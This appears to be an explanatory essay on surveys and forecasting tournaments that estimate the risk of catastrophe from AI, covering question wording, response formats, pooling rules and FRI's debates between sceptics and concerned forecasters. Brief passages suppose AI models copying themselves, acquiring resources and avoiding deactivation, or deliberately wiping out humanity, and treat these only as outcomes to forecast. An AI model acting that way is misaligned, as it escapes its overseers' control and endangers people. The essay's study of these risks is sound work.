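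The evidence for this is weak. A more capable model may have absorbed more of the literature on AI safety, where estimates tend to be high. And if the answers reflected what the models can do, newer models should give higher figures than older ones at the same price, because they are generally more capable. Kauk found no clear difference. The newer models' answers did vary less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points among the newer half of the models and 5.5 among the older half. Shared training data could easily explain the narrower spread.

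A single answer from one chatbot is even less informative. Only about half of the variation between individual answers came from differences between models and their settings. The rest appeared when Kauk asked the same model the same question again. Averages over five attempts varied much less, but a screenshot of one conversation, like those people post online, shows only one attempt.

One way to test whether models are just repeating published estimates of the risk would be to train one on text with all those estimates removed, and then ask it for its own. If it still gave 10%, it could not have copied the number, though it might have learned the arguments that led people to it. An easier test is to vary the wording and the language, since Kauk used just one English prompt. Until somebody does this, the narrow range may mislead people who ask a chatbot about the risk. They will usually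 get an answer near 10% from whichever model they ask, and may take it for a consensus that human researchers have never reached.

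## How much do wording and averaging change the number?

Kauk asked every model the extinction question in the same words, but AI Impacts used three wordings in its 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues report the following results.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General wording:** future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
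| **Control wording:** humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| **Century wording:** future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The control wording is narrower than the general one, because AI could also destroy humanity while obeying orders, for example by helping someone design a pandemic. Every catastrophe that counts under the control wording also counts under the general one, so the control wording can't describe a more likely outcome. Yet the median for the control wording was twice as high.

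Each respondent saw only one wording, so none contradicted themselves. But the wordings were assigned at random, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means, which is about 2.7 standard errors. It would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per wording, had a gap in the same direction (15.7% and 20.5%).

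If the answers reflect one population's beliefs, those beliefs are incoherent. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine, and a loss of control may do the same for extinction. Some researchers may also have read "AI advances" as excluding disasters they would blame on human failure. If so, they were answering a different question and the two figures aren't comparable.

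The wording has a smaller effect than the medians suggest. The mean for the control wording is only about a fifth higher, and the median is twice as high partly because so many people answer either 5% or 10%.

The mean estimate for the century wording is 89% of the mean for the general wording, which has no deadline. The century figure should be the lower of the two, but the gap is surprisingly small. Either researchers think nearly all the danger falls within the next hundred years, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

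Wording made a much bigger difference to the same survey's forecasts of AI progress. The date of 2047 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence came from a question about every task. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the questions also differed in other ways. For example, the people asked about every occupation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

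The estimates also depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Some named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. AI Impacts doesn't know which method is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

### Percentages and odds

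The largest known effect of this kind comes from FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online and asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage.

FRI then asked the same group again, using a form that listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

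| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", beside the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No new event justified the change. At 2%, extinction caused by AI would be as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of fifty, while at 1 in 30 million it would be a third as likely as a particular newborn becoming president.

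One probable reason is that people start with a feeling, such as "unlikely", and look for a number that fits it. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% already looks very small. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she was an optimist and put the chance at about 15%.

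With the list of rare events, people choose from a different set of numbers to express the same feeling. When FRI tested this by removing the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was smaller than anything else they had been shown, in which case their exact figures reflect FRI's list more than the risk from AI.

The "1 in X" format may also have confused some people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Someone who made that mistake and wanted to express alarm would have written a very large X.

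The experiment can't separate these explanations, because FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Readers of its forum post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which mattered more. One expected the long list of rare events to have the stronger effect. Another thought odds would produce tiny answers even with very few examples, because people mostly see odds used for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections.

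A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see the rare events. A reader proposed a shorter version in which some people would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die. If the odds group still gave very small probabilities, the format would be the cause.

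It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. By September 2024 FRI had not tried the second form on superforecasters or AI specialists. An FRI employee expected a weaker effect on both, because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and most specialists had already formed a view. A sceptical reader replied that even a much weaker effect would matter. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and a drop of three orders of magnitude, half as many as among the public, would make it about 1 in 260,000. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect may have somewhat inflated the answers in their own survey. They think a huge effect is unlikely, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures.

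Neither of FRI's two forms is very reliable when respondents have no settled view. Percentages suit people who think the risk is 5% or 50%, but push those who think it is negligible towards 1%. Odds make it easier to give tiny probabilities, but a list with many rare events suggests that a tiny probability is expected. Choosing the right form would require knowing roughly how large the risk is.

Researchers can at least test which form works better on risks whose size they know. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. Hearing about another rare risk raised her estimate and made it more accurate, so such examples don't always lower answers. FRI had begun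 a larger experiment, and its first few hundred participants forecast rare events better with some methods than with others, though nobody can check whether the methods that work for known risks also work for extinction.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that a count of cases may be clearer than a percentage below 1%, and recommends reporting small risks in more than one format. Someone inclined to give a p(doom) of 2% could likewise also write it as 1 in 50, compare it with a few familiar risks of various sizes, and see whether they still believe it.

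The public's median for AI was a similar fraction of its median for all causes on both forms, 40% on the first and 50% on the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, even though they had no stable idea of how large any of them was.

### Pooling several forecasts

Suppose five forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Combining these estimates into a single number requires a pooling rule, and three common rules give very different results.

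| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 90) ÷ 5 | 23.2% |
| Median | The middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | ⁵√(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9) = 0.0654, and 0.0654 ÷ 1.0654 | 6.1% |

The **mean** is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the five knows the true chance but has no idea which. It depends heavily on the highest answer. The 90% contributes 18 of the 23.2 percentage points, and if that forecaster had said 21% instead, the mean would be 9.4%. The mean barely changes if a forecaster says one in a billion instead of 0.1%.

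The **median** uses only the order of the answers. It would stay at 5% if the top forecaster changed from 90% to 21%, or if the bottom one changed from 0.1% to zero. This is sensible if extreme answers are mostly mistakes or attempts to make a point, but if the forecaster at 90% has noticed something the others missed, the median loses that information.

The **geometric mean of odds** first converts each probability to odds, so 20% becomes 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and 90% becomes 9. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.0654, or about 1 to 15, which converts back to 6.1%. Evidence multiplies odds under Bayes's rule, so this method averages the strength of the evidence that each forecaster seems to see. It suits forecasters who have much the same information but make independent errors in weighing it, some too high and some too low by similar factors.

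The geometric mean of the five probabilities of catastrophe is 3.9%, and that of the five probabilities of safety is 59.6%, but the two should add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, then converting back to probabilities, always gives two figures that add up to 100%.

This rule's weakness is that one very low answer can change the result a lot. If the lowest forecaster said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 6.1% to 0.4%, although the mean would barely change. A single answer of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the other four forecasters said.

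Real forecasters do give such answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum analysis of the XPT, reports that 13 of 161 predictions were no higher than about 1 in 8 trillion. Some participants, mostly superforecasters, answered exactly zero. The analysis leaves out the zeros, on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival and that these people probably meant "astronomically low". But this means that a forecaster who says one in a trillion greatly lowers the group's figure, while one who rounds the same belief to zero doesn't affect it.

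### Bates's 1.6%

Pooling becomes harder when each forecaster gives probabilities for several steps. Bates faced this problem in an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that offered prizes to people who could change its estimates of AI risk. He surveyed 42 people from the online communities that discuss the subject, using a chain of steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The chain assumed that someone invents human-level AI, so the results leave out the chance that nobody does.

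Averaging the answers for each step and multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. Bates thought this ignored how uncertain the steps were, so he had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiply the answers it picked. Repeating this 5,000 times produced 5,000 possible levels of risk. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to argue that humans shouldn't be surprised to have seen no aliens.

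Suppose a chain has two steps, and for each step half the respondents answer 3% and the other half 33%. The computer multiplies one answer for each step, so it produces four results equally often: 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. The mean is 3.24%, but three of the four results are below 1%. One low answer is enough to make the product small, because multiplying by the other answer can't raise it, even if that answer is 100%.

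The same thing happened with the survey. Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of their odds. The answers of the same 42 people can therefore support any of these numbers:

| Summary | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average of respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk | 23.2% |
| Average for each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
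| Mean of the 5,000 results | 9.65% |
| Median of the 5,000 results | Just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 results | 1.6% |

Several readers objected in the comments that the last row isn't a probability anyone should bet on. If each of the 5,000 results is a world we might be living in, the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, which one reader put at 9.65%. The worlds with a risk of 50% or more make up about 5% of the total, so they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which therefore can't be 1.6%.

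The readers were right about this. When a computer draws the steps independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, as in the small example, where 18% × 18% is 3.24%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore can't lower the mean at all. The drop from 9.65% to 1.6% comes entirely from the choice of average. (The 18.7% is higher than 9.65% because, according to another reader, its averages for the separate steps were themselves geometric means of odds.)

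Bates replied that the choice between averages mattered less to him than the spread of the results. He gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The buyer learns that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. The risk isn't 10% in either case, so the buyer should first find out who did the wiring.

That is good advice for the buyer, but an insurer still needs the mean. If the average risk is 10%, the bad electrician must have wired about 184 of every 1,000 such houses, and about 100 of the 1,000 will burn down each year. An insurer who based premiums on the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a risk of 2.3%, would collect only enough to pay for 23 fires. A foundation deciding how much to spend on AI safety is in a similar position to the insurer, unless it can first find out what kind of world it is in.

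The geometric mean is easier to justify when answers differ because of errors about a single quantity, not because they describe different possible worlds. But then it makes more sense to pool the answers for each step before multiplying the results, which gives 18.7% for the survey.

Drawing the steps independently causes a separate problem, because it combines answers from different people. Suppose that in the two-step example the people who say 3% to one step also say 3% to the other, and the rest say 33% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives either 0.09% or 10.89%, with a mean of 5.49%. Independent draws also mix optimists' answers with pessimists', which lowers the mean to 3.24%. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to such correlations and said that correcting for them would take a better statistician.

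Even without the 1.6%, the spread of the results can still be useful because it shows which step is most informative about the danger. In the survey, that step was whether AI seeking power against human wishes would go on to disempower nearly everyone. The 14 self-described experts gave this a probability of 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group, and the difference explains most of why the experts' overall estimate was higher.

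### Spread on two scales

The choice of scale on a graph also affects how closely forecasters seem to agree. In the XPT, about half of the 88 superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 0.4%, so on a percentage scale their forecasts cluster just above zero and seem to agree closely. The 29 AI experts' forecasts are scattered from near zero to near certainty.

An Effective Altruism Forum contributor plotted the data on a logarithmic scale, on which each step is a factor of ten. The superforecasters then looked more divided than the AI experts, the reverse of how the two groups look on a percentage scale. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero, which a logarithmic scale can't show. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates ranged only from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty.

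Percentage and logarithmic scales are both accurate, but they show the same change at different sizes. Moving from one in a million to one in a thousand is a change of 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to see on a percentage scale but takes up three tenfold steps on a logarithmic one. Moving from 10% to 40% covers nearly a third of the percentage scale but little more than half a step on the logarithmic one.

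The percentage scale is the better guide to how much is at stake. With 8 billion people alive, raising the probability from one in a million to one in a thousand raises expected deaths from 8,000 to 8 million, while raising it from 10% to 40% raises them from 800 million to 3.2 billion. In terms of expected deaths, the disagreement between 10% and 40% therefore matters far more. But the logarithmic scale is also useful for policy, because a government might reasonably ignore a danger with 8,000 expected deaths and spend heavily on one with 8 million.

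A logarithmic scale compresses the differences between high probabilities. It puts 50% and 99.9% close together, though humanity is 500 times as likely to survive at 50% as at 99.9%. Plotting the odds rather than the probabilities on a logarithmic scale would separate them.

Disagreement about AI accounts for only part of the factor of 100 billion. The public's median moved by a factor of 600,000 when FRI changed the form, so two forecasters who write one in a million and one in a billion may both mean only that extinction is extremely unlikely. The difference between 1% and 50% is harder to explain this way, because people know from everyday life how different those chances are.

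## What happened when sceptical and concerned forecasters debated?

Two people answering the same question can give estimates of 0.1% and 25%, a gap that the question's wording can't explain. FRI has run two experiments to test whether long debate brings people who disagree this much closer together. In the 2022 tournament, the XPT, 169 people debated many risks. In a 2023 follow-up, 22 people debated only AI for two months.

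### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risks in general. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers dealing with such risks rely on unstated forecasts. Politicians who hold a hearing on the dangers of AI must think the risk is big enough to matter, but they rarely say how big. FRI wanted experts and accurate forecasters to put their beliefs in writing, even if both groups turned out to be wrong.

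The tournament had four stages. Participants first gave probabilities and reasons on their own. They then compared forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI mixed the teams so that each side had to answer the other's arguments. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

FRI could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so it offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, for arguments that persuaded other participants, and for predicting the others' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

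| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, meaning that fewer than 5,000 people remain | 3% | 0.38% |

After months of discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their views despite the prizes for persuasion, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, FRI asked some participants again, and most kept their earlier answers.

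Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. When FRI asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. The two groups also made fairly similar short-term forecasts, which FRI has since checked against events. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

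Some participants thought the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Damien Laird wrote afterwards that people posted fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that FRI had spread the discussion over 59 questions. It asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged everyone to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

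McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a fraction of the participants. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He admitted that he was badly prepared for the others, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had almost forgotten that intelligent people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

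Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were hearing the arguments about extinction for the first time, and that two months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. If these critics were right, a longer debate between better-prepared people should have produced more agreement.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

FRI tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the experiment an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under neutral supervision. Each side has to describe the other's views fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

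FRI chose the 11 sceptics from XPT participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, had explained their forecasts well and had worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI expected the 11 concerned participants to put the risk above 10%. To find them, it asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several also had good forecasting records.

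The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and others, and most later questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when discussions became hostile.

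The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more achievable. Another member had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared.

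FRI had no comparison group of equally worried people who followed the news that spring without joining the debate. Such a group might also have moved from 25% to 20%, which would mean the debate had no measurable effect.

The sceptics didn't clearly move in either direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

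### The catastrophe they were forecasting

FRI counted either human extinction or a global collapse as an existential catastrophe. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

This definition leaves out most futures in which people survive under AI rule, because a planet run by AI could still have billions of people and a huge economy. Mara, the imaginary person who gives such futures 18% and extinction 2%, would therefore answer about 2%.

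In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. His probabilities were similar to the concerned group's, except that he thought human extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with his view who gives a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome would give only 5% to extinction, so a question about extinction would make them look much less worried than they are.

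FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%. The sceptics' figure is ten times their estimate for an existential catastrophe, so some of their optimism about that outcome came from expecting survivors. But the concerned median was still more than 30 times the sceptical one. This question doesn't address Greenblatt's objection, because it too counts only deaths.

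### Did the two sides understand each other?

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or seen the world differently in ways that had little to do with AI.

At the end, FRI tested for misunderstanding by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' own arguments were that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everybody is extremely hard, and that theories without real examples are weak evidence. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments when they described the sceptics' view. The sceptics also knew that the concerned participants thought AI was improving quickly, that alignment was technically hard, and that competition would make developers careless.

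The sceptics' summaries left out a concerned participant's argument that human survival also requires many things to go right. Soares reversed Carlsmith's chain in the same way. The omission matters because one of the sceptics' main reasons for optimism was that extinction would require a long chain of steps. The sceptics more often credited the other side with arguing that a danger this large deserves preparation even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants seldom made that argument, presumably because they didn't think the danger was unlikely.

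Listing an opponent's arguments is also easier than passing an Ideological Turing Test, and some participants still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the summaries and the many hours of work as moderate evidence against the first explanation, but leave open whether a deeper kind of understanding takes longer to develop.

### What each side could learn by 2030

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once those years have passed. FRI and the participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated the probability of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. FRI then calculated the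 risk if it didn't.

FRI ranked the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A good question concerns an event that would change the person's estimate a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. In FRI's example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a 20% chance to some reassuring event. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two figures average back to the original estimate, as they must for any consistent forecaster:

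0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The average forecast stays at 25%, but the person expects to forecast better once they know the answer. The logarithmic score measures the improvement. At 25%, their expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or −0.562. The same calculation gives −0.232 at 6.2% and −0.608 at 29.7%, so their expected score after learning the answer is 0.2 × −0.232 + 0.8 × −0.608, or −0.533. Learning the answer therefore improves the expected score by 0.029. This is about 5% of the 0.562 improvement they would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, which would raise the score to zero.

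When each participant could choose the question most useful to them, the median value was 5.3% of a crystal ball for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. When a whole group had to share one question resolving by 2030, the best question was worth only 2.4% of a crystal ball to the median concerned participant and 1.2% to the median sceptic.

The table shows some of the questions. Every figure is a separate group median, so a row doesn't necessarily describe any one person.

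| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
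| AI kills many people in one incident and more in another | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The sceptics would become 13 times as worried if AI killed people in two incidents of increasing size, but they gave this only a 1 in 400 chance of happening by 2030, so it has a low value of information for them. FRI calls events like this red flags because they would be alarming but few people expect them.

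Other questions had no value at all, because the answers would not have changed a participant's estimate of the risk. On the data page for the project, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a participant called Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate would still be 3% if that happened. People who argue about AI risk often discuss economic growth and regulation, but in both groups the median value was also zero for learning whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year or whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

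Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the researchers in the first row, who include Christiano and Soares, changed theirs, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't react. One sceptic said that if these researchers couldn't convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them later. The question about their own side may have mattered most to participants because they would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that something surprising had happened. FRI thinks this explanation is more likely than simple loyalty.

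### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

A question can be valuable to both sides without bringing them closer together. FRI therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. It did this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The best question concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the outside world. For about 40% of the pairs, a version of this question promised the largest reduction in disagreement. The following table gives the forecasts of Blake and Yael, the pair for whom its effect was typical. (The names are FRI's pseudonyms.)

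| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if there is a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if there isn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI pooled their two forecasts of the finding with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap in 2030 is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point, or about 4.5%, less than today. FRI reports a reduction of 5.35% because it measures disagreement with logarithmic scores instead of subtracting one percentage from the other.

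If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become more worried and Blake will hardly react. They will agree more only if 2030 arrives without such a finding and Yael becomes less worried. The one-point reduction in the expected gap between them depends on giving some weight to Blake's doubts that METR will find these abilities. If Yael's 31.5% probability of a finding is right, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today.

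Learning the answer to a question can close a large gap between two people only if they agree on what each answer would mean but disagree about which answer is coming. FRI describes an imaginary pair, Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so their disagreement would almost disappear once they knew whether it had happened. Blake and Yael disagree mainly about what the answer would mean. Their forecasts of METR's finding differ by a factor of two, but their estimates of the risk after the same finding differ by a factor of more than 100.

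Forecasters with low estimates also can't expect them to rise much. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. And seven years of evidence may be too little to settle a question about 2100. FRI admits that better questions may exist. It also asked about each event separately, so its figures don't show how estimates would change if several surprising events occurred together.

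Learning the answers to some questions would move the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if the five alignment researchers became much less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Since both think the researchers are unlikely to become much less worried, Riley will probably end up further from Claire. FRI estimates that learning the answer would increase their disagreement by about 10%.

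The groups expected different things by 2030, as the first table shows. But these differences explain little of their disagreement about 2100, which would still be large if both groups knew what was going to happen by 2030.

### The next thousand years

The groups agreed more when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, it asked for the chance that AI would cause at least one of three outcomes: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

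| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group therefore gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) cited this result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. For the period before 2100, the sceptics gave a 7.6% chance to the wider set of outcomes, more than 60 times their final estimate for an existential catastrophe.

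The near agreement comes partly from adding different outcomes together. The groups disagreed most about whether AI would cause human extinction without any person misusing it. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group that people would misuse AI and make life much worse (4% against 2%). Totals of 30% and 40% can therefore reflect quite different fears, as Mara and Tom's identical 20% did. The close medians also hide some disagreement, because three-quarters of the concerned group gave a lower chance of avoiding all these outcomes than the sceptics' median of 70%.

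Both groups thought AI would probably become very capable. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, including when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

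The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might include the most important ones, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. Machines might master mental work long before physical work, and they would need physical abilities to control resources. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but hardly anyone would deploy it, compared with 4% among the concerned.

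Greenblatt found the question about humans losing their place hard to interpret. He was unsure whether a yes would cover people following the advice of AI systems that really served their interests, or people gradually turning themselves into artificial minds. A person could expect AI to take over in 2045 and be happy about it.

The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Members of the same group disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk. Across both groups, ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought growth that fast would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become dangerously powerful.

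### Different starting assumptions

FRI's last explanation is that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so rapid extinction seemed unlikely to them from the start. The concerned participants thought more about what happened to other species when humans spread across the world, including the loss of large mammals on most continents. The groups chose different reference classes, and it was hard to settle which was right by arguing about AI.

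The concerned participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations. For example, the sceptics accepted that an AI might seek power as a means to other goals, but said nobody had shown this to be likely in practice.

Readers of FRI's summary disagreed about whether this is a difference in outlook. One suggested that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would be a sign of attachment to a particular conclusion. Another replied that anyone who expects a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record can only support the other side. FRI would like to find out whether the participants reason the same way about other subjects.

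The XPT offers some evidence that participants differed in how they saw risk in general, not only AI risk. According to Longterm Wiki, those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Different beliefs about AI alone would not obviously explain this pattern. But it could also come from differences in how people express small risks as percentages.

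### How far the results apply to other debates

FRI's 22 participants show that capable people can discuss AI risk at length and still disagree. They are too few and too unusual to establish how often debate changes minds.

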